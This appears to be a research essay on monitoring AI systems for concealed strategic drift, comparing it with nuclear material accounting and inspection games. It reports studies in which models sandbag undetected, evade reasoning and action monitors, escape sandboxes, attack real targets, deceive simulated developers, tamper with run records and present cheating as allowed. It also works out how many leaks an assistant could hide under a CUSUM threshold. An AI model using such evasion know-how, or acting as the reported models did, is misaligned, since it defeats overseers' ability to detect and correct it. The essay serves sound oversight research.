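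In that last case γ provides no protection. The operator could accept false alarms every ten weeks instead of every hundred, and the assistant's leaks would still not affect the readings. Only a random alarm, followed by an investigation that looked beyond the flagged messages, would reveal them. An operator can therefore calculate how much visible harm to expect, but must find out separately what share of the harm is visible.

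The readings must also be genuine. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) studies sensors that report to a central CUSUM. If an opponent controls one sensor, a simple attack makes the detection delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, as in the covert case. Here the change that the honest sensors observe can be large, because the false readings hide it. The paper proposes a scheme that restores the logarithmic delay by having the sensors run the detection among themselves. An operator who relies on a single log that the agent can edit cannot use this scheme, because it requires honest sensors.

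## How nuclear material accounting was designed for a deliberate diverter

Inspectors of civil nuclear plants have worked since the 1970s on a problem similar to concealed drift. A plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel handles tonnes of plutonium a year, dissolved in acid or as powder. Nobody can measure it exactly, so some always seems to be missing or in surplus. A real loss could come from an accidental leak, or from a government that wanted a bomb and took plutonium from its own plant in amounts small enough to pass for measurement error. The inspectors' statisticians therefore had to work out what a test could guarantee against someone who knew how the test worked.

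The suspect here is whoever runs the plant. The plant's staff correspond to the office assistant in the earlier examples, and the inspector corresponds to the company that monitors the assistant.

### Material unaccounted for

The inspector's basic figure is material unaccounted for, or MUF. For one accounting period,

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be in the plant at the end of the period. The closing inventory is the amount staff measure there. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) traces the idea to the conservation of matter: material that entered the plant is either still inside or has left. With perfect measurements and no loss, MUF would be zero.

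*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) applies the method to a model plant for the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in Germany. The plant processes about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and draws up a balance every five working days. If it begins a period with 450 kg in its equipment, receives 251 kg and sends out 251 kg as product and waste, the book inventory at the end is 450 kg. If staff measure only 446 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg.

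That is one standard deviation for a single period at this plant, so it means little. An inspector who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would act only if MUF exceeded 1.645 standard deviations, or about 6.6 kg. A theft would have to reach about 13 kg in one period for the inspector to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil plants around the world, has a stricter goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity", within a month (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

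### The best test against the hardest pattern

Over many periods, the inspector accumulates a series of balances, and a diverter can choose how to divide a theft among them. Avenhaus and colleagues treat this as a game. The diverter wants a fixed total, M, and decides how much to take in each period. The inspector decides how to combine the balances, with a 5 percent limit on false alarms over the whole series. Both know how large the measurement errors tend to be and how they are related.

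Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech published the solution in 1981. The inspector should add up all the balances and raise an alarm if the total is too large. Each closing inventory is also the next period's opening inventory, so every inventory between the first and the last cancels out of the sum, and the best test in this game does not use them. For example, if staff measure an intermediate inventory 2 kg too low, MUF rises by 2 kg in the period that ends there and falls by 2 kg in the next.

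To see why, start with the inspector. A theft of M raises the total by M on average, however the diverter spreads it. If σ is the standard deviation of the total, the probability of detection is

Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a reading from a standard bell curve falls below z. An inspector who uses the total can count on this probability against every pattern of theft.

The diverter can also prevent any inspector from doing better. A theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson shows that the best test for a pattern known in advance is a weighted sum of the balances. The weights depend on the pattern and on how the errors in different periods are related. The diverter can make the best weights all equal by taking more in the periods whose errors contribute most to the error in the total. The best test is then the plain total, even for an inspector who has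 seen the plan. The formula therefore gives the guaranteed detection probability, and neither side can improve on it alone.

### Measurement bias that persists

Avenhaus and colleagues followed the Karlsruhe plant over 60 periods, or 300 working days. If its instruments keep the same bias throughout, the standard deviation of the total is 154.38 kg. It falls to 20.8 kg if staff recalibrate the instruments after every period and the systematic errors in measuring the inventory are negligible.

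The difference comes from how bias adds up. Bias in measuring the flow of material contributes about 2.6 kg to the error of each balance. If the bias stays the same for 60 periods, it contributes 60 times as much to the total error, about 154 kg. If recalibration produces a new, independent bias each period, some of the errors cancel, and the contribution grows only by a factor of the square root of 60, to about 20 kg.

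The formula then gives these guaranteed detection probabilities:

| Total theft | Same bias throughout | Recalibrated every period |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 6% | 10% |
| 30 kg | 7% | 42% |
| 68 kg | 11% | 95% |
| 508 kg | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The test would raise an alarm 5 percent of the time with nothing missing, so a 7 percent detection rate for a theft of almost four significant quantities is barely better than chance. Recalibration improves detection a great deal, but the inspector would still miss more than half of such thefts.

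Persistent bias also undermines the square-root limit on harm, which holds only if errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the inspector watched the Karlsruhe plant for 120 periods instead of 60, the standard deviation would rise from 20.8 to about 29 kg with recalibration. Without recalibration, it would rise from 154 to about 309 kg, so the amount a diverter could hide would double when the time doubled. The operator of an AI system has the same problem if the baseline is slightly wrong, because the same error enters every later reading and more weeks of data don't average it out.

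Real plants have had errors of this size. Lyman cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the large plant at Rokkasho in Japan. With a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent and one full inventory a year, about 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, would have to go missing before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. The IAEA still expected an uncertainty of 1 percent at such plants in 2001.

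### Losses with gaps and steady losses

A diverter who doesn't choose the pattern that is hardest to detect is much easier to catch. Avenhaus and colleagues tried nine other patterns, in which material disappeared in 40 successive periods, in two blocks of six, or in every fifth period for a while, and assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments. An inspector who knew the pattern in advance and used the best test for it had a 92 to 99.9 percent chance of detecting a 30 kg loss. For the same plant, errors and loss, the detection probability guaranteed against any pattern is 7 percent.

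All nine patterns leave some periods untouched, and the inspector can use those periods to estimate the bias. Suppose 0.75 kg disappears in each of the first 40 periods and nothing in the last 20. Subtracting twice the total for the last 20 periods from the total for the first 40 cancels the persistent bias and leaves the missing 30 kg. Given the plant's error figures, the result has a standard deviation of about 11 kg, which is low enough to detect the loss about 87 percent of the time. The best test for this pattern detects it 97 percent of the time. In the hardest pattern to detect, nearly the same amount disappears in every period, so the inspector can't make this comparison and the loss looks like one more persistent bias.

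Inspectors usually don't know the pattern, so Avenhaus and colleagues also compared tests that do not require it. One is a CUSUM on the balances themselves. Another first subtracts from each balance whatever the earlier balances would have predicted, and then runs a CUSUM on what is left. With no recalibration and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the detection probabilities were as follows:

| Test | 50 kg, nine patterns with gaps | 50 kg, hardest pattern | 500 kg, hardest pattern |
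|---|---|---|---|
| Total for all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 95% |
| CUSUM on the balances | 9% | 9% | 94% |
| CUSUM after subtracting predictions | 95–99.9% | 5% | 26% |

The CUSUM that subtracts predictions based on earlier balances is excellent at detecting losses that start or stop. It detects a steady 50 kg theft no better than an alarm that sounds at random, because the earlier balances already include the theft, so the predictions include it too. A moving baseline for an AI system has the same weakness.

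In one case, 50 kg disappeared evenly over the first 40 periods. The test gave little warning during the theft, then detected the change back to normal, on average around period 50. A shift in an AI system's readings might likewise mark the end of bad behaviour rather than its beginning.

Avenhaus and colleagues recommend splitting the false-alarm allowance between two tests, one based on the running total and one that subtracts predictions. Together the tests cover far more patterns than either does alone, but they can't remove the persistent bias, so a steady theft of 50 kg would still usually succeed.

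### Certain or timely detection

The test with the highest guarantee produces no result until all 60 periods are over, which takes a year and a half at the Karlsruhe plant's working pace. A diverter who started early might have built a weapon by then. To detect a theft sooner, the inspector has to test the balances as they arrive, and each extra test uses up part of the false-alarm allowance.

In 1985, Avenhaus and colleagues wrote that nobody had an optimal test for detecting a loss as quickly as possible with a given average time between false alarms. Moustakides proved a year later that CUSUM is optimal in this sense, but only for independent readings and a known change. The proof therefore doesn't cover nuclear material accounting, where material balances are correlated and the diverter chooses the change.

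Testing earlier can reduce the chance of detection only modestly. When Avenhaus and colleagues tested the running total after every period as well as at the end, the probability of detecting a steady theft of 500 kg fell from 94.5 to 90.3 percent. However, the diverter's best response also changes to taking everything in the last period, when the earlier tests have already used up part of the allowance for false alarms and found nothing. Inspectors can make such timing harder by also coming at random times.

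In all these calculations, the diverter chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it. Avenhaus and Zamir studied a two-period game in which the diverter can stop partway. The diverter takes part of the material in the first period, and both sides see the resulting balance. The inspector may raise an alarm at once. If there is no alarm, the diverter decides whether to take the rest. The diverter gains nothing from an incomplete theft, and the inspector's payoff is lower when detection is late.

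When detection time does not matter and the diverter cannot stop, the inspector's strategy is again to test the total. When time matters, the inspector also raises an alarm after the first period if the balance is high enough. In the solution that Avenhaus and Zamir calculated, the diverter never stops partway, because any balance high enough to make stopping attractive would already have led the inspector to raise an alarm. They did not prove that every solution has this form, although they strongly suspected that the diverter would choose between honesty and a single diversion plan.

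Placing a value on early detection changed the players' strategies more than the results. In one set of calculations, Avenhaus and Zamir made late detection 12 times as bad for the inspector. The diverter's share in the first period fell from 50 to 32 percent, and the inspector needed a much smaller discrepancy to raise an early alarm. Yet the share of thefts that went undetected fell only from 61 to 60 percent, while false alarms rose from 8 to 11 percent. An AI system that could read its own monitor might likewise gain less than expected if the operator saw the same readings and could act on them first. However, a two-period game is weak evidence about a deployment that lasts months.

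### The leak at Thorp

Inspectors and plant staff can also miss a large loss that nobody is trying to hide. In 2004 a pipe leading to an accounting tank began to crack at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in the north of England, and highly radioactive liquid ran onto the floor of a sealed cell. When staff found the leak in April 2005, the cell held 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Livens and Bodel in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. None of it escaped the cell, and nobody was hurt. According to the plant's safety case, staff would detect such a leak within a few days, but they took at least eight months.

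The accounts showed signs of the leak well before staff acted. Nuclear Engineering International reports the sequence of events from the plant operator's inquiry. For each batch of fuel, Thorp compared the nuclear material that should have arrived with the material it recovered, and the two normally agreed to within 0.45 percent. In August 2004 the gap was 0.59 percent, which raised no concern. In March 2005 the gap for the next batch was 3 percent. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff blamed the complicated calculation and the plant kept running. Managers decided to look inside the cell only after final figures of 3.9 and 9 percent arrived for two other batches in mid-April.

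Other measurements could have revealed the leak earlier. The gauge for liquid on the cell floor was stuck. It had raised more than 100 false alarms in the preceding months, and operators investigated only two of them, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). In August 2004 a sample from the floor contained about 50 grams of uranium per litre. The laboratory faxed the result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it into the system until the leak was discovered. Staff told the inquiry they had thought such a large leak was inconceivable and the paperwork had to be wrong.

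Nobody was trying to keep the leak below a threshold, and the 3 percent gap was more than six times the normal margin. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that anyone has concealed a loss. Thorp also shows a limit of the detection formula, which gives the probability that the figures cross a threshold but assumes that someone then investigates. If staff dismissed half of all genuine alarms as errors, the real chance of detection would be half what the formula gives.

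Livens and Bodel point out that the accounting system existed to check compliance with international commitments, not to monitor the plant. It still revealed a loss that the dedicated instruments had not alerted anyone to, because missing material would eventually leave a gap in the accounts. Lyman gives the system less credit. In 2001 the company and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as fully operational, but Lyman found no sign that Euratom noticed the leak any sooner than the staff did.

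Innocent discrepancies can also hide theft. At a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, MUF grew to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994 as powder stuck to the equipment. Instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken at least 8 kg. The company spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in 1996 it reported that MUF was below 10 kg. Accidental drift in an AI system could similarly hide strategic drift, so it may be worth investigating even when it does little harm itself.

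### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The test of the total works because matter is conserved. Anyone who takes 30 kg of plutonium raises the true shortfall by 30 kg, whatever method they use. But information can be copied, so the office assistant can send a contract to its favoured supplier while the original stays on the company's server, leaving nothing missing from any count.

An operator can come closer to material accounting when an agent uses a resource that gets used up, such as money or computing time. For example, the trading agents that Arike and colleagues studied had a fixed budget, and an auditor could have checked their purchases against it. But such an audit would detect only harm that involved using up or misspending the budget.

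Inspectors also agree on what counts as a harmful amount. They use 8 kg, based on what a bomb requires, and can therefore state how far a given plant falls short of the goal. Nobody has a comparable figure for leaked documents or sabotaged code, so an operator must choose a value for M before calculating a guaranteed probability.

The plant's measurement errors are also easier to estimate, because staff can check a scale against a known weight that has nothing to do with the suspected diverter. A drift monitor's baseline usually comes from the AI system's own output, which is closer to letting the diverter supply the weights. The tests that Avenhaus and colleagues compared also assume that nobody has falsified the plant's records. They note that inspectors would have to verify the data separately. An operator whose AI system could edit its own logs would have to do the same.

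Finally, a government has something to lose if inspectors catch it. In the game that Avenhaus and Zamir analyse, an inspector who makes the test slightly stricter than the equilibrium requires can make honesty the better choice for the diverter. If we ignore false alarms, a 7 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a diverter who would lose about 13 times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, so a weak test can prevent thefts that it would probably have missed. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system only if the system cared what its developers would do after catching it, and an operator who doesn't know the system's goals can't assume that it does.

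## Whether present AI systems can hold a monitored signal steady

A diverter at a nuclear plant knows that inspectors are checking the accounts and can decide how much to take. The office assistant with the favoured supplier would need similar knowledge of its monitor and control over its flagged messages, and would have to use both without being asked. Researchers have tested AI systems for awareness, control and inclination, mostly in separate experiments, and a result on one provides little evidence about the others. For example, a model that leaves something out of its reasoning on request has shown that it can, but not whether it would do so unasked. Redwood Research argues that developers can use measurements of such abilities to decide how far to trust a model's good results in safety tests.

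### The 2025 tests

In 2025 Google DeepMind tested the leading models of that spring, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Eleven tasks measured situational awareness, here meaning whether a model understood its own set-up well enough to get round a limit, such as a cap on how much it could write. The most capable models passed two tasks, and six were never solved by any model.

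Five more tasks measured stealth. In each, the model had an ordinary job and a forbidden side task to complete without getting caught, and it passed if it did better than half of the people who had tried it. The most capable models passed two of the five. In one four-step task, a model playing a personal assistant had to make its user miss a meeting, knowing that the user might read a log of its actions. Models completed the first step, sometimes completed one more and almost never completed the other two, while people always completed at least three.

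The researchers concluded that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming in real use, even if they had the wrong goals. In a companion study, they pushed models to evade a monitor that read their reasoning, on tasks that the models could do well only by reasoning in writing. Some succeeded, but only with a lot of help from the researchers.

Google DeepMind expected that its conclusion would no longer hold as models improved. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. The 2025 results are useful mainly as a starting point, because later models do much better on several of the same abilities.

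### Recognising a test or a monitor

Recent models often write that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5, and in 51 percent at the highest setting. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that in the December 2026 study by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

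Models can also distinguish tests from real use internally without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Given a random evaluation prompt and a random prompt typical of real use, the probe at each model's best layer rated the evaluation prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore carry some information about whether they are in a test, although these results alone do not show that they use it.

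How well a model can tell a test from real use depends on how realistic the test is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and examined whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish the simulation from real use. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a UK AISI simulation of a coding agent's work, which models could barely tell from the institute's real records.

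OpenAI built a similar simulation from 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. It kept the earlier part of each conversation, had Astra produce the next turn, and used another model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to pick the real record from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of these simulated sessions, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models.

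Models also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with real internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

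If a system tried to behave well only in tests, it would miss an opportunity to misbehave whenever it took real use for a test, and its developers would catch it whenever it took a test for real use. The Mythos 5 results also make a model's written remarks about testing harder to interpret, because a model may call a situation simulated without good reason.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several studies that distinguish recognition from a change in behaviour. One found that only 5 of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether they thought they were observed. Another found that writing about being evaluated had a limited effect on behaviour.

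Most of this research is about tests, whereas a drift monitor runs during ordinary work. A system may not need special skill to know about such a monitor. OpenAI states publicly that it monitors all of Astra's work with tools, so a later model could learn this from its training data or assume it. Keeping a drift statistic steady would require more specific knowledge, such as which behaviour the operator measures, how much it normally varies and how close the running total is to the threshold. Tests of whether a model can recognise an evaluation do not measure whether it has this knowledge.

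### Control over written reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a test of how well models can control their visible reasoning. In each of its more than 13,000 tasks, a model had to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a word or writing in a certain style. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction. Business Standard reports that scores across 13 models ranged from 0.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 15.4 percent. Some models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and then broke it. Larger models scored slightly higher, and telling a model that it was being evaluated raised its score modestly.

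A model that can control one piece of its reasoning 15.4 percent of the time would control three separate pieces about 0.4 percent of the time, if its chances were independent. An operator who read such a model's reasoning every week would have had little reason to worry about deliberate editing.

By September, OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra significantly better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning, and had reported a substantial fall in monitorability. Part of that fall appeared under ordinary conditions, without researchers encouraging concealment. In those conditions, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

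OpenAI also ran adversarial tests, in which it instructed or encouraged Astra to evade monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught by monitors built to detect this, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. In another test, OpenAI only told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then sometimes wrote disproportionately less reasoning, which occasionally let it evade a monitor with access to nothing else. A drift monitor could detect a sudden fall in the length of reasoning, but only if the operator had a baseline from before the model learned of the monitor.

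Of the existing results, deliberate underperformance comes closest to holding a drift statistic steady, because the model controls a score that someone else is measuring. However, a researcher had asked Astra to underperform. Astra also had to keep this up only for the length of an evaluation, whereas the office assistant would have to hold its flagged share steady for months.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use steganography, which means hiding the reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. The company infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary, calls the claim about steganography unjustified. The system card's results give this criticism some support. If a model can underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, its failure on a test of hidden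 reasoning is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. There is no sign that Astra failed the test on purpose, and OpenAI's finding is still evidence, but it isn't enough to support a safety case by itself.

In their December study, Taylor and colleagues tested control in another way, by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but, 凤凰网 reports, still had difficulty keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The study measured only what models did when explicitly instructed, not how often they omit things in real use.

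The difficulty of holding a monitored signal steady through long reasoning helps the operator. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that in practical settings a monitor that reads the reasoning outperforms one that sees only actions. It describes frontier models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. But this advantage applies only to tasks that require a model to write at length, and such tasks are becoming fewer.

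### What increases control

Training may explain why Astra's reasoning was easier to control. OpenAI's November study, which linked better pretraining to stronger unwritten reasoning, also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

Astra fits this account. Its control over its reasoning grew, especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had not seen this in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, so the cause probably differs from that of Google's training accident. It is also quite confident that architectural changes were not responsible. Astra's unwritten reasoning improved as its control increased, but OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

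A developer who never penalises a model for what its reasoning contains removes one known reason for the model to hide things. But if ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model's control over its reasoning, the developer could still end up with reasoning that a strategic system could edit.

### Monitors that see only actions

An operator who can't rely on an agent's reasoning may have to monitor its actions instead. Taylor and colleagues tested this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. For models tested earlier, the figure was below 15 percent. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 percent.

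The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 percent of runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The 16 percent figure is the better estimate of how often this model escapes undetected when someone asks it to, but the 45 percent figure is more relevant to scheming, where a system has already decided to try.

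Other conditions made escape easier than it might be in practice. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the highest rates came from the weakest sandbox. When an escape required the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly every case. The remaining 55 percent of attempts may include some that failed for reasons other than detection, so that figure isn't a detection rate.

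Still, the comparison with earlier models is a bad sign for monitors of this kind. UK AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but its researchers see no indication that the trend will reverse on its own.

Monitoring only a system's actions works better for some harms than for others. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are obvious enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor work on safety research is much harder to detect, because it can look like an honest mistake. The office assistant's leaks are similarly hard to detect, since an email with an attachment to an outside supplier may be legitimate.

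### What models do without being asked

Evidence about whether models are inclined to sabotage is more reassuring. UK AISI placed models in simulated safety research with no instruction to misbehave and found no spontaneous sabotage. The judge model flagged a few runs as sabotage, but the institute checked them by hand and attributed the flags to judging errors. However, most models sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way when they took over. The institute later ran its sabotage tests on GPT-6 Astra and again found no unprompted sabotage.

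Google reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The tests are directly relevant to drift monitors because they gave the model a chance to act against monitoring, but a model might recognise tests of this kind. Google acknowledges that Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, which makes a clean result harder to confirm from the model's reasoning.

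Taylor also wrote in May 2026, again as a personal view, that AI systems doing bad things deliberately can usually be caught, for example through their reasoning or because they admit it. Taylor added that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what was to come. This assessment predates GPT-6 Astra and the December study, which Taylor co-wrote.

AI models have not reliably admitted to breaking rules. UK AISI recorded how often five models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats these rates as lower limits because the automated monitor that counted the cheating may have missed some. When asked about the behaviour, the models described it as wrong in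 fewer than half the cases and often presented it as allowed. The institute does not take the cheating as proof of intent to deceive. It found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods make a large difference.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried, in real use, to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents were open about this in their reasoning, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. These agents showed some inclination to interfere with oversight, but they did not also use the control over reasoning that models have shown when asked.

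### Better behaviour or better recognition?

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why inclination is so difficult to measure. Astra misbehaved much less in nearly every test, while its awareness of being tested increased:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Kept going after a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
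| Attacked a planted honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Showed awareness of evaluation in simulated coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |

One explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra to behave better. The tests with blocked commands and warnings support this, because OpenAI wrote them after Astra's training finished, so the model could not have practised on them. In the honeypot test, Sol's reasoning covered how the honeypot was constructed, while Astra's was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. If Astra avoided the honeypot because it had recognised the test, its reasoning did not usually show this.

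The other explanation is that Astra more often realised it was in a test and held back. OpenAI checked this in its coding simulation by removing every case in which either model had written about being evaluated. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is useful evidence, but the check misses cases in which a model recognised the test without writing about it. Apollo concluded that the low rates in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra was highly aware of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

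Another weakness of the flag count is that OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information. In the full simulation, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The same counts would result if the two models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught a little under half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. OpenAI does not suggest that this happened, and this explanation would not account for the honeypot result, because an attack on a honeypot is visible in the model's actions.

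Rare behaviour is easy to miss even when a model does not try to hide it. Apollo found Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It had tested Sol with only 100 runs, a sample that would have had about a 16 percent chance of catching Astra even once. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 control runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would cause.

An external test by UK AISI also found more serious misconduct. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes deceiving simulated developers. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this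 influenced its actions.

### Holding a signal steady over time

These experiments measure whether a model recognises a test, edits a piece of reasoning or gets past a monitor during a single task. None of them follows a system that gradually departs from its baseline while keeping a drift statistic within its limit. Concealed strategic drift would require a system to combine those abilities and use them consistently over many tasks. The system might also have to remember how much it had already departed, although one without such a memory could still depart only rarely.

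The monitors in these experiments also judge individual runs, while a drift monitor adds up many readings, and this difference can help a strategic system. The office assistant's operator normally sees 16 flagged messages a week. A CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard deviation has no upward trend until that average rises by more than two. If the checker flagged 85 percent of leaks, the assistant could leak about 2.4 documents a week without creating an upward trend. If the checker flagged 55 percent, the assistant could leak about 3.6, and if it flagged 10 percent, about 20.

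An operator who investigated every flag would be much harder to evade. If the checker flagged 55 percent of leaks and investigators recognised each one they saw, the assistant would have about a 2 percent chance of getting five documents out undetected. To have even odds of leaking one a week for a year undetected, it would need a 98.7 percent chance of getting each one past the checker. These figures assume that the chances are independent. If the checker always missed a certain type of leak, every leak of that type would get through. The operator would also have to investigate about 830 flagged messages a year, most of them harmless.

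## Which assumptions must change

Few companies would investigate about 830 mostly harmless emails a year just because an assistant might be leaking information. An operator who reads only part of an agent's work can still learn a lot about a strategic system, but would have to replace the five assumptions behind an ordinary monitor with ones that hold even if the system is trying to escape notice. Each replacement has a drawback. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use a model safely without trusting it, likewise assume that the model may work against its monitor.

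### Checks the system cannot predict

Ordinary monitors are built on the assumption that drift does not depend on the monitor. An operator can't make this true of a strategic system, but can choose checks so that the system has nothing useful to learn. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets out the mathematics for choosing such checks. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources verifies that another party is following agreed rules, which that party may have an interest in breaking. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish these games from quality control, the field that produced drift monitors, because quality control has no strategic adversary.

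Suppose the office assistant works 20 days a month and reviewers have time to read everything it sends on four of them. If they always read Friday's messages and the assistant knows it, the assistant can leak from Monday to Thursday and they will never catch it. If they draw the four days at random, they have a 20 percent chance of catching a single leak, whichever day the assistant picks. No other way of choosing four days guarantees a higher chance, because checking some days more often would mean checking others less often, and the assistant would leak on the less-checked days.

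Repeated leaks are much riskier for the assistant. If it leaks on five different days, the chance that all four checks miss is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17, or about 28 percent, so the reviewers catch it about 72 percent of the time.

| Situation | One leak | Five leaks on different days |
|---|---|---|
| Random days, reviewers recognise every leak | 20% | 72% |
| Random days, reviewers recognise half of the leaks | 10% | 43% |
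| The assistant knows the days | 0% | 0% |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise a leak when they read it and the assistant cannot detect a check in time to hold back. Avenhaus and Krieger treat inspections that the other side can observe as a separate case, because it can then base its decisions on them.

Even learning about checks afterwards would help the assistant. If it knew that reviewers made exactly four checks a month, it could wait for the fourth and then leak without being checked. At least one day would remain 80 percent of the time. The reviewers could prevent this by deciding each day separately, with a 20 percent chance of a check, so that the assistant couldn't use past checks to predict future ones. Their chance of catching at least one of five leaks would fall slightly, to 67 percent, and about one month in 87 would have no checks at all.

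Alternatively, the operator could keep complete records and wait until the month ended to draw the days for review. The assistant would then have no schedule to discover while it was working. But the reviewers might find a leak weeks late, and they would find nothing if the assistant could alter the records.

Random timing can also shorten the delay before leaking is discovered. Suppose a full audit at the end of each month would reveal any leaking, and the operator can run one extra audit during the month. If the extra audit always comes halfway through, the assistant can start just after it and leak for half a month. Suppose instead that the operator picks the date at random, so that the chance of the audit having happened by the time a fraction t of the month has passed is −ln(1 − t). This chance reaches 100 percent at t ≈ 0.63. If the assistant can't tell whether the audit has happened,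 the average time from its first leak to discovery is at most 1/e of a month (about 37 percent), whenever it starts. In a month of 20 working days, that is 7.4 days instead of 10. Avenhaus and Krieger extend this model, known as Diamond's, to several audits and to audits that make mistakes.

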